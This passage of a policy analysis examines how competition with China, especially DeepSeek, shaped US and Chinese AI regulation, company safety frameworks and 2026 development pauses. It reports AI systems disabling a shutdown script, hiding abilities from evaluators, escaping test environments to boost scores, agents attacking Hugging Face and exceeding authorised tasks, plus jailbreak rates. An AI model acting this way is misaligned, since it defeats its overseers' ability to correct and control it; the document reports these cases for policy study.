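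Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. OpenAI's position on state law fits this description. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safeguards for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm, arguing that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, four months before DeepSeek released R1. In 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane still cited the bill as the kind of law companies needed protection from.

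### The Action Plan and federal pre-emption

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests for national security risks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The administration was therefore willing to support safety work, but mostly work that would not delay a company's next model.

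By then Congress had rejected a more direct form of pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Some Republicans who worried about China also wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians from AI, which is why Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise.

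In November, Trump again called for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, writing that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Congress left pre-emption out of that year's defence bill. On 11 December he signed an executive order that created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order could not cancel existing state laws, though it could discourage states from passing new ones.

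Trump still held this view in September 2026, when several AI executives wanted to slow down. In *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War*, Chen quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". These statements are consistent with the lighter regulation he favoured before R1, so they don't show whether DeepSeek strengthened his policy.

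### State laws passed despite the China argument

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new law, signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state regulation. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

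Opponents had used the China argument against these laws. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said that the New York bill would help China win. The argument did not stop the bill, but the final version was weaker. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's agreement with legislators removed this ban and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

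Companies had lobbied against the bill, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's. This explains the changes more simply than Chinese influence does, though China may also have influenced them. California began moving towards a weaker law with the 2024 veto, before R1's release. Counting laws would miss this kind of weakening, and attributing it to DeepSeek would require evidence from the negotiations.

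### Faster releases and competitor clauses

Companies provide more direct evidence. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor and wrote in the same post that "we will pull up some releases". An earlier release is not necessarily less careful, however, since a company may have finished its tests and been waiting for a better date.

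In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition, but the rivals named in the article were American companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, though the article does not show how much.

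That month OpenAI also adopted a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

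Marginal risk is the extra harm that OpenAI's own decision would cause. In a hypothetical example, 100 people want to use AI for an attack. OpenAI's current safeguards let two succeed, and looser ones would let 20. Loosening them adds 18 successful attackers if nobody else offers a similar model, but only three if a downloadable Chinese model already helps 15 of those 18. OpenAI could then call its contribution small, even though many more attacks succeed than before the Chinese release.

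The calculation depends on the Chinese model being as useful to attackers as OpenAI's. If it is eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4, some of the 15 may still need OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would prevent a downward spiral if both companies made it, since neither could go below the other. But it requires very little when the rival is DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under CAISI's jailbreak test, so an American model that answered half of them would still be more protective. Limiting risk therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept it.

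OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of this clause. Under the framework, rivals can also affect decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they routinely consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, which does not require a separate announcement. Both provisions may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

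Anthropic went further in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with plans Anthropic expected to carry out whatever other developers did, and recommendations it would follow fully only if they did too. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

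The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, they mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or help to speed up AI progress dramatically:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
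| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

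The last row is an inference from the gap between the other three. DeepSeek could create this situation without acting recklessly, by coming close to the frontier and publishing too little about its safety work. Anthropic would then not have strong evidence about every competitor, and the promise in the second row would not apply.

A clause of this kind can also change what the law requires of a developer. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework. If that framework lets the developer relax its safeguards after a rival's release, a release by a laboratory in Hangzhou can change the developer's obligations under Californian law. The state's legislators would not have voted for the change, and its regulators would have no power over the laboratory. Anthropic says it handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents, so its appendix would not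 necessarily have this effect.

Anthropic did not name DeepSeek as its reason for changing the policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks quoted by *PC Gamer*. Anthropic's closest competitors in early 2026 included OpenAI and Google, so it could have made the same decision even if DeepSeek had never existed.

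The idea behind the change also predated R1. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the new version says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have understood the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

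### Pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

Companies paused some work in 2026 despite their fear of losing ground. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI also found signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both as evidence of growing risk. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August.

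Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports both remarks. Unlike Sacks, who had cited others' progress to argue for fewer rules, Pachocki used it as a reason for more safety work.

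A longer interruption began in September, after an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it described as unrelated to any safety incident.

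These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay even when it believes it is in a race, but not how much of its lead it would give up. Six weeks is about a sixth of DeepSeek's estimated eight-month lag, so Anthropic could accept the delay and stay ahead if DeepSeek was the rival it feared. The same delay could let an American company a few weeks behind take the lead.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited its September pause as a reason for common standards that would let developers be cautious without losing ground. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories were taking comparable precautions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. They wanted developers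 to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold.

Employees had already asked for outside help in July, when more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress summarises their argument in three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and governments should build the ability to control its pace. The signatories asked the US government to do this through international coordination. They wanted more caution but did not expect any company or country to provide it alone.

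On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that took its name from the letter. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

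Amodei said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. DeepSeek's estimated lag is less than a year, so a slowdown of that length could use up the American lead. This helps explain why his essay about slowing down also called for stronger action against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower progress at the frontier might also slow them and preserve more of the lead.

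Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that the plan would give away the American advantage. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* also objected, but called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is really racing, because it makes rivals feel less secure and discourages them from talking to one another. If a real race follows, the competitors have reason to neglect safety and may come into conflict. Winning could also be dangerous because of the power it would bring. They recommended presenting AI as a shared opportunity and asked researchers to question claims that a race was under way.

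In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would develop the same models if he slowed down. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he also compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The article links Chinese researchers' hostility to Amodei's statements about China. Liu is only one employee, but readers in China's technology community strongly supported him. In the race models, a follower who fears losing this much is more willing to take risks.

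In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci makes a similar complaint about Amodei's essay, which described China as a "grave danger". He accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat but doubts that China would negotiate on those terms. He suggests that each side emphasise what both would lose in a disaster.

There are reasons to take the competition seriously whether or not it is called a race. In 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies compete with American ones for the same customers, and China's army could use powerful AI. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead because the leaders in AI can shape its rules, and that the United States should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that race language partly reflected real changes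 in strategy.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

The two sides often mean different things by a race. One is competition with no finish line, like that between carmakers, in which a few months of safety tests cost a company some sales. In the other, the first country to reach a certain level of AI gains permanent control, so the same few months could decide which country wins. DeepSeek's progress is good evidence of the first kind of race but little evidence of the second, because a close follower that gives away its models' weights could just as easily mean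 that no lead will last.

### What DeepSeek caused

The public record contains no clear case of an American government weakening a safety rule because of DeepSeek. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI before the reaction to R1, OpenAI had opposed state regulation in 2024, and the Senate and three states rejected the argument that competition with China required lighter regulation in their most important decisions. R1 gave opponents of regulation a vivid example and may have won them some support, but they were already pursuing the same policies.

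The evidence about companies is stronger, though it does not prove that safety suffered. Altman said he would bring releases forward in response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI has not published the test schedules that would show whether it checked those models less carefully. Anthropic clearly weakened its promise to pause and cited competition as the reason. It did not name a competitor, and its American rivals were closer competitors than DeepSeek.

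Public evidence covers laws that legislators passed or rejected, but it misses bills that nobody introduced because they expected opponents to raise competition with China, and tests that managers shortened without telling anyone. Company records of planned and actual testing times before and after R1 would help measure how much testing was shortened, especially if they also showed which rivals the company was discussing when it changed its plans.

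## China as the controller of its own laboratories

DeepSeek is beyond the reach of most foreign regulators, but Chinese officials can inspect its offices, question its managers and stop a release. In a control structure drawn from Beijing's perspective, the company is a controlled process. How far this oversight protects people in other countries depends on which risks the officials try to control.

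### The control structure around DeepSeek

The Communist Party's leadership sets the general aims, and government bodies turn them into rules. The most important of these for DeepSeek is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also the office of a party commission, so the same officials exercise party and state authority.

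| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Decides which AI services may open to the public and polices their content | Security assessments and filings |
| TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Writes technical standards and safety frameworks | Advice from companies that help to write them |
| Ministry of Commerce | Registers, licenses or bans exports of technology | Registration forms |
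| CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and publishes results | Test results |
| Local governments | Register apps built on models already on file, and subsidise developers | Applications from companies |
| DeepSeek's managers | Decide what to train, test and release | Internal tests |

Some of these controllers are close to the industry. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI. The working group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models, and one of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

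Local governments also want AI companies to grow. The city of Beijing ran a computing voucher programme in 2026, and Lawfare describes municipalities as competing to hand out such rewards. A subsidy is a control action in Leveson's broad sense, and these subsidies encourage developers to expand whether or not they are careful.

### What the rules cover

Three binding measures form the core of China's AI rules, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026): the algorithm provisions of 2022, the deep synthesis provisions of 2023 and the Interim Measures for generative AI of 2023. Officials have since added others. The last three columns below are an interpretation of what each measure covers:

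| Measure | Binding on developers? | Trigger | Open-weight release | Internal use | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | Yes | Recommending content to the public | No | No | No |
| Deep synthesis and labelling rules | Yes | Offering or spreading AI-generated content | No | No | No |
| Interim Measures | Yes | Offering generative AI to the mainland public | Not by itself | No | Barely |
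| Amended Cybersecurity Law, AI article | No new duties | None | No | No | Only in general terms |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No | None | As a risk to manage | As advice | Yes |
| Rules on human-like AI | Yes | Offering companion-like services to the public | No | No | No |
| Draft export controls | Registration only, so far | Sending listed technology abroad | Yes, with exceptions | No | Mainly cyberattacks |

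The Interim Measures matter most for a chatbot like DeepSeek's. Seven national authorities issued them jointly (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a developer must assess the service's security and file its algorithm. A company that builds a product on a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a law firm founded in Beijing.

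An organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt from these duties, so DeepSeek could run a dangerous model in its own offices without filing it. The Measures also seem not to cover publishing weights on a foreign website, whereas the EU's AI Act can treat a free download as placing a model on the market.

The security assessment mostly covers content. Providers must meet a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains. A 2024 TC260 document that preceded this standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The document requires models to answer at least 90% of a sample of test questions acceptably and to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should not answer.

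A 95% refusal rate can keep most banned opinions off a popular chatbot. It is a poor safeguard against someone who wants help with a weapon and needs only one useful answer. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal how to word the next question.

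Labelling rules have driven stricter enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Labels help people recognise AI-generated text and images, but they do not limit what a model can do. The rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, also aim to protect users. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version dropped some draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

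Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to improve AI ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China reads it as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. *Boiling the Frog* connects it to the duty to assess a service before launch, but that duty already existed under the Interim Measures.

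### The safety frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risks that the binding rules mostly leave out. The first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The new version also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and introduced principles for grading risks by severity. The Carnegie Endowment says version 2.0 is non-binding but may preview later standards and regulations.

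TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, describes some of these dangers as having already occurred in tests. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

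The framework acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. This even-handed treatment suits the Chinese government because China's leading developers publish their weights.

Officials are turning part of this work into firmer rules. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. They have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report. The standard could give regulators a test that developers must pass, but its effect on DeepSeek would depend on whether it applied to agents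 used only inside a company.

### Export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover open weights directly. The draft lists 23 AI technologies. Comments were due by 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

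The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Other advanced models would need a licence if they met any one of three conditions:

- **Computing power:** training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
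- **Rank:** the model is in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold. No DeepSeek model had exceeded 2 trillion parameters by late October. The ranking condition is therefore the most likely to apply to DeepSeek's next model, especially since a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough.

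A licence may be easy to get. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans "automatic licensing" for some open-source exports and that the draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an app or a paid connection. The developer could at least monitor that use.

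Some developers are already more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Alibaba also kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. The proposed ban probably contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In August, two months before the ban was proposed, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

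The controls would apply when technology leaves China. They do not appear to stop a developer from training an attack-capable model or using it within China. They would therefore protect foreigners from a downloadable model of this kind, but would not give Chinese regulators any say over how carefully a laboratory handles one.

### What developers publish and what others find

DeepSeek has published some safety tests. In its R1 paper in *Nature*, it rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model was combined with an external system that filters risky conversations. DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could jailbreak the model and that retraining could weaken its safeguards. The filter is part of DeepSeek's own service, so people who download the weights get only the model's built-in safety.

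Unlike a one-off report on a finished model, a frontier safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards or delay a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that have published and updated fuller frameworks, all American or American-owned. It also finds that these frameworks "have weak teeth", with few independent audits.

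DeepSeek did not join a second round of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Other Chinese companies had signed the international commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but none had fulfilled them by late 2025. Compliance elsewhere was also inconsistent. The most detailed Chinese framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a process for managing frontier risks, along with test results.

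Chinese institutions have also tested DeepSeek's models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025 and rated two as high risk. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Registration for its assessments is voluntary, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

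Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform for frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August its risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China (2026). These trends are across the models it monitors, so they are weak evidence about DeepSeek. Concordia is independent of DeepSeek, although it has worked with the laboratory whose director leads TC260's safety group.

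Foreign testers have given some of the clearest warnings about Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 easy to jailbreak, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Open weights make outside testing easier. Chinese regulators can read the results, but testers usually publish them after the model has been released.

### Which conditions Beijing meets

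The Chinese government meets the condition of **action** more fully than any other government could. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal. If the government can undo the sale of a company abroad, it can presumably delay a release by a company in Hangzhou. However, it has no specific rule for when officials should do so for most frontier risks, and it has no such power over copies that people have already downloaded.

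China partly meets the condition of having a **goal**. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But Framework 3.0 also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. DeepSeek's managers could reasonably conclude that releasing a model late would disappoint officials more than testing it lightly.

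China's **model** of the process is improving. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab can test for some dangerous abilities, and Framework 3.0 describes recent failures in detail. Content tests are much more developed because regulators have used them for years to decide which services may launch.

**Observability** is the condition China meets least well for frontier risks. Regulators see a service when its developer files it, and the new export register may show them which technologies are about to leave the country, but neither gives them a regular view of models in internal use. Amodei has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has made no such proposal.

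Chinese officials could probably demand to see more. The legal access to company servers that DHS cited when it banned DeepSeek would also help a Chinese safety inspector. But an inspector needs to know which model to examine and which tests to run, and no public evidence shows that officials use their access for safety inspections.

### Other goals or convergence

China's binding rules support the view that it controls its laboratories tightly, but they mainly address political content, fraud, privacy and the protection of minors. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. In September 2026, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks from AI, starting with threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security"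 (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). In its statement, the ministry did not ask Chinese companies to slow down.

The word "safety" can obscure this difference because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official document about AI *anquan* may list chemical weapons alongside political rumours. A Western reader who knows only that China has strict AI safety rules could easily overestimate how much they reduce the risk of a disaster.

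The case for convergence relies on newer documents. Three successive frameworks have given increasing attention to loss of control, and the latest describes much the same failures that worry American laboratories. The draft export rule uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as California's SB 53, and the commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

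California uses the shared threshold to decide which developers must publish a safety framework, while China would use it to decide which technology needs permission to be exported. A ministry protecting valuable technology from foreign rivals might choose the same number, so the threshold is weaker evidence than the ban on exporting attack-capable AI, which refers directly to dangerous behaviour.

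Both readings can be true, because China has used binding rules mainly for other goals while its advisers and some of its regulators increasingly share Western worries about frontier models. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said Chinese leaders had opened the subject for discussion but had not made up their minds. If the mandatory agent standard requires developers to check for dangerous abilities before using a powerful model internally, China will have gone further than most Western governments. If it covers only consumer products, the first reading will remain the better guide to what DeepSeek has to do.

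Open weights make it harder for Beijing to decide how tightly to control its laboratories. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that they win foreign users and goodwill, and help Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says officials may set different rules for different levels of risk. This would let most models stay open, but someone would have to assess each model's risk before release.

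### American laboratories as the outsiders

In a Chinese national model of oversight, OpenAI and Anthropic are the foreign developers, and China treats them much as the United States treats DeepSeek. The Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Multinational companies therefore often use Chinese models for their Chinese customers. Mercedes-Benz, for example, built its in-car assistant in China on a ByteDance model.

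People still reach American models through resellers, and on 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned against using them. According to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, the ministry is concerned that resellers may keep users' data and sell it to other developers for training, swap an expensive model for a cheap one, or send confidential material to servers abroad. A month later, Beijing called Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, a security back door. That same week, US House committees were investigating American companies that used Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*).

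Chen also warned about attacks from outside China, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. A ban inside China would not prevent such attacks, and he proposed strengthening security at home.

China also worries about its supply of chips and software. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI because they could cut Chinese developers off from both. Washington presents its export controls as a way to control a dangerous process, but in the Chinese framework they are a disturbance.

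The United States can examine China's frontier models more easily than China can examine American ones. CAISI can download DeepSeek's models and test them however it chooses. A Chinese institute cannot do this with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic offers the model only to selected organisations and keeps its weights private. Chinese officials have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how well it prevents misuse.

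## A global model: peer governments, an international body and verification

The US and Chinese governments each oversee their own laboratories and treat the other's as outsiders. A global model includes all of these laboratories within one boundary, so OpenAI and DeepSeek both become controlled processes. The analyst must then name the controller at the top. No government has authority over both companies, so the top level must be either an international body that can give orders to states or a group of governments that each control their own laboratories and coordinate as equals.

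### An international body above states

In the first design, an international body sets rules for states, states apply them to their laboratories, and inspectors report to the body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works partly this way. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

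The IAEA has much more power to observe than to act. It can't impose sanctions itself, and a determined country can leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An AI agency built on the same plan would have another weakness, because the United States and China, which have the leading laboratories, can both veto any Security Council decision to punish them.

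The UN's existing AI bodies have no power to inspect or punish anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other groups. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They could improve governments' knowledge of AI, which is the model condition for control, but would not bind AI laboratories.

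Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. A year later, at the city's World AI Conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such a group could share technology and agree on standards, but without the United States it would have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic.

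The United States is unlikely to accept an authority above it soon. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI.

### Governments as peer controllers

In the second design, the US government controls American laboratories, the Chinese government controls Chinese ones, and the two exchange information without needing an authority above them. They are peer controllers because their actions affect the same outcome, such as whether any laboratory loses control of a dangerous system.

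Suppose American laboratories have a 10% chance of causing a global disaster over some period and Chinese laboratories have the same chance independently. The combined risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If the United States halves its own risk to 5%, the total risk falls only to 14.5%. If both countries halve theirs, it falls to just under 10%. Each government can reduce the total alone, but how far it falls also depends on the other government. These numbers are invented, and they leave out race pressure, which could raise one country's risk when the other becomes more careful.

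Peer governments can also correct each other's mistakes. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The American regulator, which had certified it, waited until 13 March. A single world regulator that shared the American view would have let the planes fly for two more days.

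### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching the same point near Überlingen, Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The Swiss company Skyguide managed that airspace from Zurich. Its controller was working alone at two workstations, and technicians had taken part of his warning system and his main telephone lines out of service.

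The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after his instruction, the two aircraft's coordinated onboard warning systems instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the onboard system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the onboard instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

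Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked if both crews had followed the same source. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses the accident to show how two controllers can each act reasonably and together cause a loss. German investigators found that the official guidance on which instruction takes priority was incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later clarified that pilots must follow the onboard warning if it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

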